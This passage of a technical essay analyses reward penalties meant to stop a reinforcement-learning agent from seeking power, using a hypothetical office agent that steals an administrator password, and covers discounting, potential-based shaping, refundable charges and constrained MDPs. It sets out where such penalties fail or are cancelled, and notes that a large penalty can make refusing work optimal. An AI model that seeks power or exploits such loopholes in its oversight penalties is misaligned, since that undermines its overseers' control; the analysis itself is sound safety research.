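For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives a penalty of about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The penalty grows so quickly because a point lost 1,000 steps from now counts for less than 1/20,000 of a point lost today.

In this model, most of the deterrence comes from the loss of all future task reward, which can be worth as much as 100 points, so a penalty of 0.11 per step may not be enough by itself to deter an agent from taking power. With no delay, any C above zero would be sufficient. If the agent keeps earning task reward after taking power, the same comparison of best and worst cases gives a holding penalty of (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ, and a one-time penalty must be 1/(1 − γ) times as large. The table shows the results for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

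| Delay before the charge | Work stops, charge at every step | Work continues, charge at every step | Work continues, single charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 1.11 | 111 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 2.73 | 273 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

These are worst cases, in which power raises the reward from the minimum to the maximum. In the office, the return advantage is 9.4 points at γ = 0.99. If the only penalty comes at an audit 1,000 steps after the agent uses the password, it has to be about 218,000 points. At γ = 0.999 the agent stands to gain ten times as much, but it also discounts the audit far less, so a penalty of about 270 points is enough. As the agent becomes more far-sighted, an immediate penalty for acquiring power has to grow, while a late one can shrink.

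Ending the agent's work can be a stronger deterrent than any plausible penalty in points. Honest work is worth 50 points to the office agent at γ = 0.99. If the company permanently ends the job within 183 steps of the theft, the agent's earnings until then are worth less than 50 points, even at the faster rate. The agent therefore does better by working honestly, even if the theft carries no penalty in points.

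Massiani and colleagues conclude from their formula that when one bad state leads to another, penalizing the earlier one is better. Applied to power-seeking, this favors penalizing the agent when it uses the password rather than when the damage occurs.

### The Minmax penalty

In both of these theorems, an agent in a safe state can avoid failure with certainty. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) allows for chance, such as an agent sometimes slipping as it crosses a grid next to lava. Each attempt ends in a safe or an unsafe final state. A policy is safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, even if that minimum is above zero. The paper defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are.

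They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time that a policy can take to reach a final state, considering only policies that do eventually finish. The controllability κ is the smallest difference, other than zero, that the choice of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending. If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a penalty is certain to be sufficient if it exceeds

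(R_max − R_min) · D/κ

Suppose an optimal policy were riskier than necessary. Switching to a safer policy would lower the probability of the penalty by at least κ, and so reduce the expected penalty by at least κ times its size. The agent would lose at most (R_max − R_min) · D in task rewards. With a penalty above the threshold, the switch would therefore raise the agent's return, so the riskier policy could not have been optimal.

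For a job of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1,000 points if the agent fully controls whether it ends up in an unsafe state. If its choices may change the probability by only 1 percentage point, the threshold is 100,000, because a shortcut could raise the agent's reward by the maximum on every step but lead to the penalty only once in a hundred attempts.

An earlier version of the theorem also claimed, incorrectly, that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. Suppose the agent is one step from a safe exit that gives a reward of 1 and one step from an unsafe exit that gives 0. Both D and κ are 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent chooses the safe exit even with no penalty. The satellite that earns points only at its target is a similar case. By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had replaced the exact threshold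 with lower and upper bounds and had proved that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all environments is unlikely to exist.

The latest method from Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), avoids the calculation. The agent tracks its highest and lowest estimates of the value of any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. In the office at γ = 0.99, the values with and without the rights are 60 and 50, so the penalty is 10 points, just above the return advantage of 9.4. This works only once the agent's estimates are accurate. Before the agent has learned what the rights are worth, its estimates may differ by much less, which would make the penalty smaller.

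### Power as an unsafe state

These results apply only after someone has specified which states are unsafe. It is easy to tell whether a robot has fallen over, but power comes in degrees, and which of two positions gives more of it can depend on the agent's goal. If the designer penalizes only full administrator rights, the agent can collect individual permissions short of that without penalty. Even an enormous penalty for obtaining the password doesn't help if the agent can use a colleague's open session without penalty.

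The approach of Thomas and colleagues, in which the engineer lists only the final harms, only partly avoids this. A company could penalize the agent for locking out the human administrators and let it work out which earlier steps to avoid, but the theorem rules out only steps that make the harm inevitable. Administrator rights make a lockout possible, and an agent that has them can still refrain. An optimal policy would therefore never lock anyone out, but it might well take the rights. If the designer wants the agent to be unable to lock anyone out, taking the rights must also be penalized.

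Bounded rewards are a more reasonable assumption, because the designer usually sets the range, but the resulting thresholds are loose. In the office, the worst-case threshold for a single immediate charge is 100 points, about ten times what is necessary. The excess is harmless for an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that too large a penalty can lengthen training in practice. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues add that it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They also warn that their proof fails when a neural network approximates the values, because the values inside and outside the viability kernel no longer vary independently. They leave open whether some finite penalty is still enough in that case.

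A penalty can keep an agent out of the penalized states only if the agent has some way to avoid them. *The Weakest Link* (2026) states this condition for language models trained under a worst-case limit on a running cost. As the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy avoids the penalized region if at least one policy can satisfy the limit. If none can, every policy incurs the penalty. For the office agent, payroll work might require access to bank details that the designer has classed as power. The agent can usually still avoid the penalty by refusing the work, and a large enough penalty makes refusing optimal.

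Accidents can have the same effect. Suppose each step of ordinary work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that a faulty program gives the agent administrator rights, which the auditors revoke at once. A penalty of 5,000 points then takes away an expected 0.5 points per step, as much as the work earns, so under any larger penalty the agent does best to stop working. The penalty on the password can be far below that limit, since it only has to exceed 9.4 points. But suppose there is also a shortcut that is worth 9.4 points by itself and leads to the rights once in 1,000 attempts. Deterring it takes a penalty of 9,400 points, so no single penalty can stop the agent from using the shortcut and still keep it working. The designer could penalize only rights that the agent set out to obtain, but would then need a reliable way to tell them from rights it received by accident.

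## Penalties that leave the best policy unchanged

Refunding the penalty would solve the problem of accidents. Suppose the designer subtracts 5,000 points when the agent gains the rights and returns them when it loses the rights. If the auditors revoke accidental rights one step later, the agent loses only 50 points after discounting at γ = 0.99, or an average of 0.005 points per step of ordinary work. But the refund may cancel the whole deterrent, depending on how the designer calculates it, and a theorem from 1999 shows when this happens.

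### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

The theorem is about reward shaping, adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because on each lap it earned points while riding toward the goal and lost none while riding away.

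Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that rules this out. (Russell is the computer scientist who later argued with LeCun.) The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any bounded potentials, as long as the task goes on indefinitely with γ below 1.

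To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The shaping therefore changes the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies.

The Q-values show the same thing for single decisions. Klassen starts from the Bellman equation for the original task, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, and adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right:

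Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state shifts by the same amount, and the best action remains the best.

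The theorem also has a converse. If F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task. This doesn't imply that F changes the best policy in the designer's own task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that another form may still preserve the best policy under particular dynamics, though none does so under all dynamics. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a similar invariance result in 1975, and later work proved the converse under weaker assumptions about the dynamics.

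This invariance helps a designer who shapes rewards to speed up learning, but a designer who penalizes power needs the penalty to change the best policy. The theorem shows that potential-based penalties can't do this, but it doesn't guarantee that other penalties will. The original 5-point acquisition penalty in the office isn't potential-based, yet the agent still takes the rights because they are worth 9.4 points. If they were worth 4 points, the same penalty would change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, a larger set than the potential-based changes.

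Some penalties are potential-based without looking like it. Subtracting 0.05 points at every step, whether or not the agent has the rights, is the same as giving every state a potential of 5 when γ = 0.99. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this equivalence for any constant shift in reward in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a constant shift can change the best policy in tasks that end, because the agent can affect how many steps it is penalized for.

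### A refundable charge for power

Let P(s) measure the agent's power in state s. In the office it might be 1 when the agent has the administrator rights and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the designer charges

c(γP(s′) − P(s))

on every step, where c sets the price of power. Subtracting this charge from the reward is the same as adding potential-based shaping with Φ = −cP. The charge therefore deters nothing, however large c is and however accurately P measures power.

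With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 9.9 points when it takes the rights, but later gains offset this loss exactly. On each later step with the rights, the penalty is 10 × (0.99 − 1) = −0.1, so the agent gains 0.1 points, and the discounted sum of these gains is 9.9. If the agent gives up the rights, it receives 10 points at once, which equals the discounted value of continuing to gain 0.1 per step. A designer who checks only the step where the agent takes the rights would wrongly conclude that the penalty is large enough, because 9.9 exceeds the return advantage of 9.4. At c = 1,000, the agent would lose 990 points and then gain 10 per step, and the rights would still be worth 9.4.

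The charge cancels out only if it is calculated with the agent's own discount factor. If the designer uses γ = 0.99 and the agent discounts at 0.999, the agent still loses 9.9 points when it takes the rights, but the payments of 0.1 are now worth 99.9 points to it, so it gains a net 90 points for taking power.

### Leaving out the discount factor or the refund

A simpler charge is c times the change in power, without γ. This small difference turns it into a real penalty:

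c(P(s′) − P(s)) = c(γP(s′) − P(s)) + c(1 − γ)P(s′)

Since c(γP(s′) − P(s)) has no effect on the optimal policy, all the deterrence comes from the holding penalty, c(1 − γ)P(s′). At γ = 0.99 and c = 10, this penalty is 0.1 points per step. It starts on the step when the agent takes the rights, so its discounted total is 10 points, which just outweighs the return advantage of 9.4. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses the same algebra to separate an agent's progress toward a goal from a small term that accrues at every step.

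As γ approaches 1, the holding penalty shrinks toward zero, while the gain from the rights stays at 0.1 points per step. At γ = 0.999, the penalty is 0.01 points per step and still totals 10 points, but the rights are now worth 99.4 points. To keep the holding penalty at 0.1, the designer would have to raise c to 100 at γ = 0.999 and to 1,000 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1, the holding penalty is zero because the simple difference is then itself potential-based.

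The discount factor is easy to leave out by accident. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards as code. They note that these rewards don't enforce the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The lack of a guarantee is a drawback when the aim is faster learning, but a penalty on changes in power deters an agent from acquiring power only because the correction is missing.

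Even without the discount factor, the refund cancels most of the penalty for using power briefly. An agent that takes the rights, uses them on the next step and gives them up at once loses 10 points and gets back the equivalent of 9.9. The net penalty is 0.1 points, while the rights may be worth 0.5 points on a step when a missing approval would have blocked the agent's work.

To prevent this, the designer can penalize increases in power and give no points back when power falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that a one-sided term like this adds up to half the sum of the absolute changes around any closed loop. The cyclist rode in circles because a one-sided bonus accumulates in this way. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with a one-sided bonus for getting closer to a goal, none of 20 training runs learned the task. Accumulation is useful in a penalty, because the agent loses another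 10 points each time it takes the rights. If the designer instead penalizes the absolute change, as attainable utility preservation does with its own measure of power, the agent also loses points when it gives the rights up.

The table compares total discounted charges in the office at c = 10 and γ = 0.99. For an agent that already has the rights, the last column gives the total charge for giving them up now minus the total charge for keeping them. A negative figure means that giving them up earns points.

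| Charge per step | Takes the rights and keeps them | Takes the rights and gives them up 10 steps later | Gives up rights it already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(γP(s′) − P(s)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c(P(s′) − P(s)) | 10 | 0.96 | −10 |
| c times any increase in P | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| c times the absolute change in P | 10 | 19.0 | 10 |

If the agent keeps the rights for good, the last three charges are each equivalent to an acquisition penalty of 10 points, which is far too small at γ = 0.999. The charge on absolute changes also discourages an agent from returning rights it received by accident. The charge on increases alone doesn't discourage this, but it again penalizes the accident itself, which is the problem the refund was meant to solve.

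### When the task ends

In a task that stops after N steps, the potentials no longer cancel completely. The shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can influence the last state, s_N, so the leftover term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and chooses the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

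With the refundable charge for power, the leftover is a penalty of cγᴺP(s_N) for ending the job with power. Suppose the office job lasts 100 steps, γ is 0.99 and c is 20. An agent that takes the rights on the first step and keeps them to the end gains 5.7 points from faster work but loses 7.3 to this penalty. If it can give up the rights on the last step, it avoids the penalty and still gains 5.5 points. The charge therefore deters only acquisitions that the agent can't reverse before the job ends.

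Without discounting, the leftover never shrinks, but with discounting it becomes negligible in longer jobs. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) derive a horizon beyond which the leftover can no longer change the optimal policy. That horizon depends on the gap in return between the best policy and the next best. If the agent's only alternative to taking the rights is to ignore the password, the gap is 9.4 points and their formula gives a horizon of about 250 steps.

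The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which Grześ proves is enough to restore invariance. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue beyond it. Müller and Kudenko apply the rule to time limits as well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar apply it only when the agent reaches the goal or dies, and accept a small leftover after 324 steps. For a penalty on power, the remedy removes the only deterrent, because an agent that still has the rights on the last step gets the full penalty back, as if it had given them up.

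### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A designer may want to measure the power that an action brings as well as the power in a state. Potentials can include actions, which makes the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. This reward lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it compares actions.

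If the designer forgets this correction, a penalty for power can strengthen the incentive to take it. Suppose P(s, a) is 1 for taking the password and for everything the agent does with the rights, and 0 otherwise. With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the penalty of 9.9 points falls on the step before the agent takes the rights, because that step's reward depends on the next action. When the agent has to choose, this penalty is already in the past. Taking the rights then adds 0.1 points on that step and every later one, a discounted total of 10 points, so the return advantage of taking them rises from 9.4 to 19.4.

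The potential can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy stays the same if the shaping reward is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where k counts the steps. The potential used when the agent enters a state is then also used when it leaves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training. By the same result, a shaping penalty of this form based on a learned measure of power does not deter the agent from acquiring power, even if the measure keeps improving.

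However, the charge and its refund have to match. Suppose the designer doubles c from 10 to 20 while the agent has the rights, and uses the new value for every later step. The agent was charged 10 points for acquiring the rights and can now get 20 back by giving them up, so it gains 10 points. The designer meant the increase as a stronger deterrent, but it rewards the agent for having taken power early. Bahrpeyma describes a similar mismatch in systems that train on stored experience. If the software recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the standard form for that moment, though the agent is then learning a slightly different task after each update.

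Behboudian and colleagues found an error of this kind in a published method that learned potentials for actions from a person's advice. The method's inventors had claimed that it needed no correction if the potentials started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the best policy could change anyway. They derived a correction that kept the best policy unchanged, but with it even good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. Phasing out a power penalty in this way restores the original incentive to take power.

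Shaping can preserve the best policy without being potential-based. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that such rewards exist in any non-trivial environment. Their method adjusts an added reward only if it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. The ideal version of this method would leave a 5-point penalty for taking the password unchanged, because taking it would still be the best choice. If the designer set the penalty at 20 points, the method would add a penalty of just over 10.6 points for ignoring the password, so that taking it remained the better choice.

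### Effects on an agent that is still learning

A refundable charge can affect what an agent does before it has found the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn from the same experiences by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects its estimates step by step. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Wiewiora proved that both agents make the same corrections at every step. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as they do under most common selection rules.

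Since Φ is −cP, a refundable charge with c = 10 has the same effect on the office agent as lowering its initial estimates by 10 points for every action it can take once it has the rights. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and each update corrects a tenth of the error. The first time the agent takes the password, it loses 9.9 points and lowers its estimate for that action to −0.99, so honest work now looks better. It corrects this estimate only if it tries the password again in later jobs and learns what the rights bring over time. If training ends before then, the charge has deterred the agent even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

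How long this lasts depends on how the agent explores. Wiewiora notes that agents whose initial estimates are too low may need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to find a goal. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Their agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but it failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

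Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for every modern method. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, and it fails for potentials that change over time. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline from the estimated returns, which can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. Many of these methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned to include the potential in its predictions, the errors that drive learning are the same as without shaping. The penalty can still influence the agent while the critic is inaccurate.

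In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, shaping sometimes made learning worse. They trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of deadly lava, using potentials based on the distance to the goal. With the wider field of view, 22.5 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava without shaping, compared with 53.3 percent when the potential was the straight-line distance. One reason is the rule that sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which gives the agent a large immediate reward for stepping into the lava. A refundable charge for power creates a similar incentive, because an agent with the rights gets its refund as soon as the job ends, even if it ends the job by failing. In an easier grid without lava and with a narrower view, all 10 runs without shaping learned to reach the goal, but 3 of 10 runs with a shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev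 and Dandekar could not fully explain these failures.

Delaying the refund can disrupt training even more. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that gives bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step. To cancel a bonus from many steps earlier, the final deduction has to offset all the discounting since then. In the office at γ = 0.99, refunding a charge of 10 points at the end of a 1,000-step job would take about 229,000 points. The method worked in small grids, but when Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, which has long episodes, the agent never scored.

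*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes invariance as a claim about which policy learning ends with, not how fast learning gets there, and notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. A refundable charge may therefore keep the office agent away from the password in a test during training, but the effect disappears if the agent goes on to learn the optimal policy.

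## Setting a limit on power and deriving the penalty from it

A designer who penalizes power has to choose how many points to deduct for it, and the right number depends on how much reward the power brings. It may be easier to decide how much power is acceptable. For example, a company might tolerate an agent that uses administrator rights in one job out of five because some departments take days to approve anything. The designer can impose that limit directly and calculate the corresponding penalty.

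### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must not exceed a limit d:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is still the expected return of policy π from the task. C(π), which earlier stood for penalties in points, is now the expected discounted total of a cost in units of power. Suppose the agent finds the password on its first step. If the cost is 1 when the agent takes the rights and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the probability that it takes them. If the cost is 1 on every step that the agent holds the rights, (1 − γ)C(π) is the share of its discounted time that it holds them.

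The limit applies to an average, so its effect depends on what the designer averages over. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example in which the best choice in one state depends on how often the agent starts in the other. Suppose only one job in ten in the office contains a stray password. A limit of one acquisition per five jobs then has no effect, and the agent can take the rights whenever it finds a password.

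Discounting loosens the limit too. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 incurred after 161 steps counts as slightly less than 0.2. If the password stays available, the agent can wait that long, take the rights with certainty and still satisfy a limit of 0.2. To limit the probability that the agent ever takes them, the designer has to leave the cost undiscounted while discounting the rewards. Using different discount factors can make the problem harder to solve. Szepesvári cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that with many limits and a different discount factor for each, even checking whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard.

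### A linear program over frequencies

A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because early choices affect which states the agent visits later. The problem becomes much simpler if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The discounted frequency of action a in state s is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over all steps t. These frequencies add up to 1. Multiplying each one by the reward for that state and action, adding up the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the return. The return is therefore linear in the frequencies, and so is the total cost.

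Not every table of frequencies is possible, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there:

Σ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The first sum runs over the actions in s, the second over all earlier states and actions, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These equations are also linear, so finding the best frequencies under a limit is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its frequency there.

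The solution may require randomness. Szepesvári, drawing on Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, notes that at least one optimal policy acts randomly in no more states than there are limits. With a single limit on power, the office agent could follow a fixed rule everywhere except at the password, where it would take the rights with some probability.

A company may not want an agent that decides at random whether to break a rule, since its behavior would be hard to explain or audit. But Szepesvári shows that policies without randomness can earn far less reward, and that checking whether any of them satisfies the limits is NP-hard. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe an exception in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. If states and actions vary continuously, and noise spreads the outcomes so that no single state has a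 positive probability, policies without randomness do as well as randomized ones. A robot with noisy sensors and motors may meet this condition, but an office agent with one password doesn't.

### The price of the limit

To turn the limit into a penalty, the designer chooses a weight λ, which must not be negative, and subtracts λ points for each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

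This expression is the Lagrangian, L, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Since λd is the same for every policy, maximizing L means solving an ordinary MDP in which each action earns r − λc, where c is the action's cost. The multiplier is therefore a fixed per-step penalty for each unit of cost.

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves, and R* the best return within the limit. A policy within the limit loses nothing from the added term, so D(λ) is an upper bound on R* for every λ. The weight λ* gives the lowest such bound. In many optimization problems, even the lowest bound is higher than R*, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a constrained MDP has no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

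The proof averages the frequencies of the best policies for two different limits. Some policy produces these averaged frequencies, and its return and power are the averages of the original two. A limit halfway between the two therefore allows at least the average of their returns. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of permitted power adds no more return than the one before.

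The slope of this function at d is λ*, the extra return per unit of additional cost allowed when the designer relaxes the limit slightly. Suppose, as before, that the rights are worth 0.5 points on one step in five and nothing on the others, and that the agent can take them up and drop them freely. If the agent may hold them on 10 percent of steps, one more step of possession would bring 0.5 points, so λ* is 0.5. If it may hold them on 30 percent of steps, it already has them whenever they are useful, so λ* is zero.

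For neural networks, the theorem holds only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the frequencies can be off by up to ε/(1 − γ). A more far-sighted agent therefore needs a more accurate network for the same guarantee.

### Two policies

Suppose a modest policy earns 10 points and never takes power, while an acquiring policy earns 110 points and has a cost of 1. The limit is d = 0.2. The best the agent can do within it is to follow the acquiring policy with probability 0.2 and the modest one otherwise, which earns

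0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30

The Lagrangian is 10 + 0.2λ for the modest policy and 110 − 0.8λ for the acquiring one. D(λ) is the larger of the two, and it is lowest where they are equal, at λ* = 100. Both are then 30, which is also the best return within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

But no fixed penalty reliably produces the mixture. If the penalty is 99 points, the agent always acquires power and reaches five times the limit. If it is 101, the agent never acquires power and earns 10 points when it could have earned 30. At exactly 100, every mixture has the same value, including the two pure policies, so the agent has no incentive to choose a probability of 0.2 over any other.

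Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example from ordinary optimization. They minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to the limit sin x ≤ ε. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If we replace the limit with a penalty of c sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for any c below 1 and at 0 for any c above 1. At c = 1 these two points tie, but neither is the solution. The constrained MDP avoids this problem because an agent can mix two policies and the mixture is itself a policy. At λ*, the right mixture is among the best policies, though others may tie with it.

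The difficulty disappears if the company wants no acquisitions at all, because a large enough fixed penalty can enforce a ban, even though it can't reliably enforce a quota. With d = 0, the right answer is the modest policy, and any penalty above 100 produces it. Slater's condition fails here, since no policy has a cost below zero, but a finite MDP can be written as a linear program, so the duality gap is still zero. The required penalty is the highest gain per unit of expected cost that any policy offers, which is why the shortcut that rarely led to the rights needed a penalty of 9,400 points.

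### How the price grows with the horizon

A short argument gives an upper bound on λ* without solving the problem. Take any policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare, and call the unused part of its limit the slack. At λ*, the Lagrangian of this safe policy is its return plus λ* times the slack. That can't exceed D(λ*), which equals R* because there is no gap. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R* − return of the safe policy) / slack

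Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this bound for discounted constrained MDPs in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. The bound is exact in the two-policy example, where it equals (30 − 10)/0.2 = 100.

If the cost arises once, when the agent takes power, the slack doesn't depend on the horizon. If the limit on the probability of taking power is 0.2, the slack can't exceed 0.2. But the possible loss of return can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 1/((1 − γ) × slack), the form Rozada and colleagues use.

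If holding power counts against the limit at every step, the total also grows with the horizon. When the limit is a fixed share of the agent's discounted time, the slack contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ) as the return, so the factor cancels when the return is divided by the slack. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves a bound of this kind, where the penalty is at most 1 divided by the slack and the horizon does not appear in the formula.

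The table applies both cases to the office agent, which can take the rights on its first step and keep them permanently. The worst-case bounds assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| What the limit restricts | Price at γ = 0.99 | Price at γ = 0.999 | Worst case at γ = 0.99 | Worst case at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the rights, at most 0.2 | 9.4 | 99.4 | 500 | 5,000 |
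| Share of discounted time with the rights, at most 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 5 | 5 |

These derived penalties match the break-even penalties from the direct calculations once the half point the agent gives up to take the rights is included. As with a holding penalty, the derived penalty for a recurring cost rises substantially with the horizon only if the gain compounds.

### Why the price does not determine the policy

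Even when the gap has been proved to be zero, finding λ* and training the agent on r − λ*c may not produce the best policy within the limit. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it will the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best mixture or breaks the limit, the MDP with penalty λ* must have several optimal policies, and training may end in the wrong one.

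He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy. She has to randomize only because Bob could change his strategy to exploit anything else. A fixed λ* can't adjust to the agent's strategy as Bob can to Alice's.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem, makes the same point with an agent that monitors two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its goal is to spend the rest at a third place, its base. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can return to the base or stay where it is. One optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every state, which divides the agent's time equally among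 the three places.

Suppose the designer drops the two requirements and gives the agent 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ per step in the first region and λ₂ per step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, so it can't spend a third in each region. If the higher weight is above 1, the agent moves to that region and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal. These are the correct multipliers, but they don't determine how the agent should behave.

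This bears on the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can describe all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot express a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

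For the office agent, the designer can get around this obstacle by changing the states. Suppose the company draws a random number before each job, records it in the state, and uses it to waive the penalty in one job out of five. With a penalty of 150 points in the other four, the agent in the two-policy example acquires power in exactly a fifth of its jobs and earns 30 points on average. An ordinary per-step penalty is then enough, because the company has done the randomizing. The company could get the same result by granting the rights in a fifth of jobs and banning them in the rest.

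### Adjusting the price during training

In practice, the designer rarely knows λ* in advance. Primal-dual methods search for it while the agent learns. In each round, the agent trains for a while on r − λc, and the software measures its average cost C over a batch of episodes. It then raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

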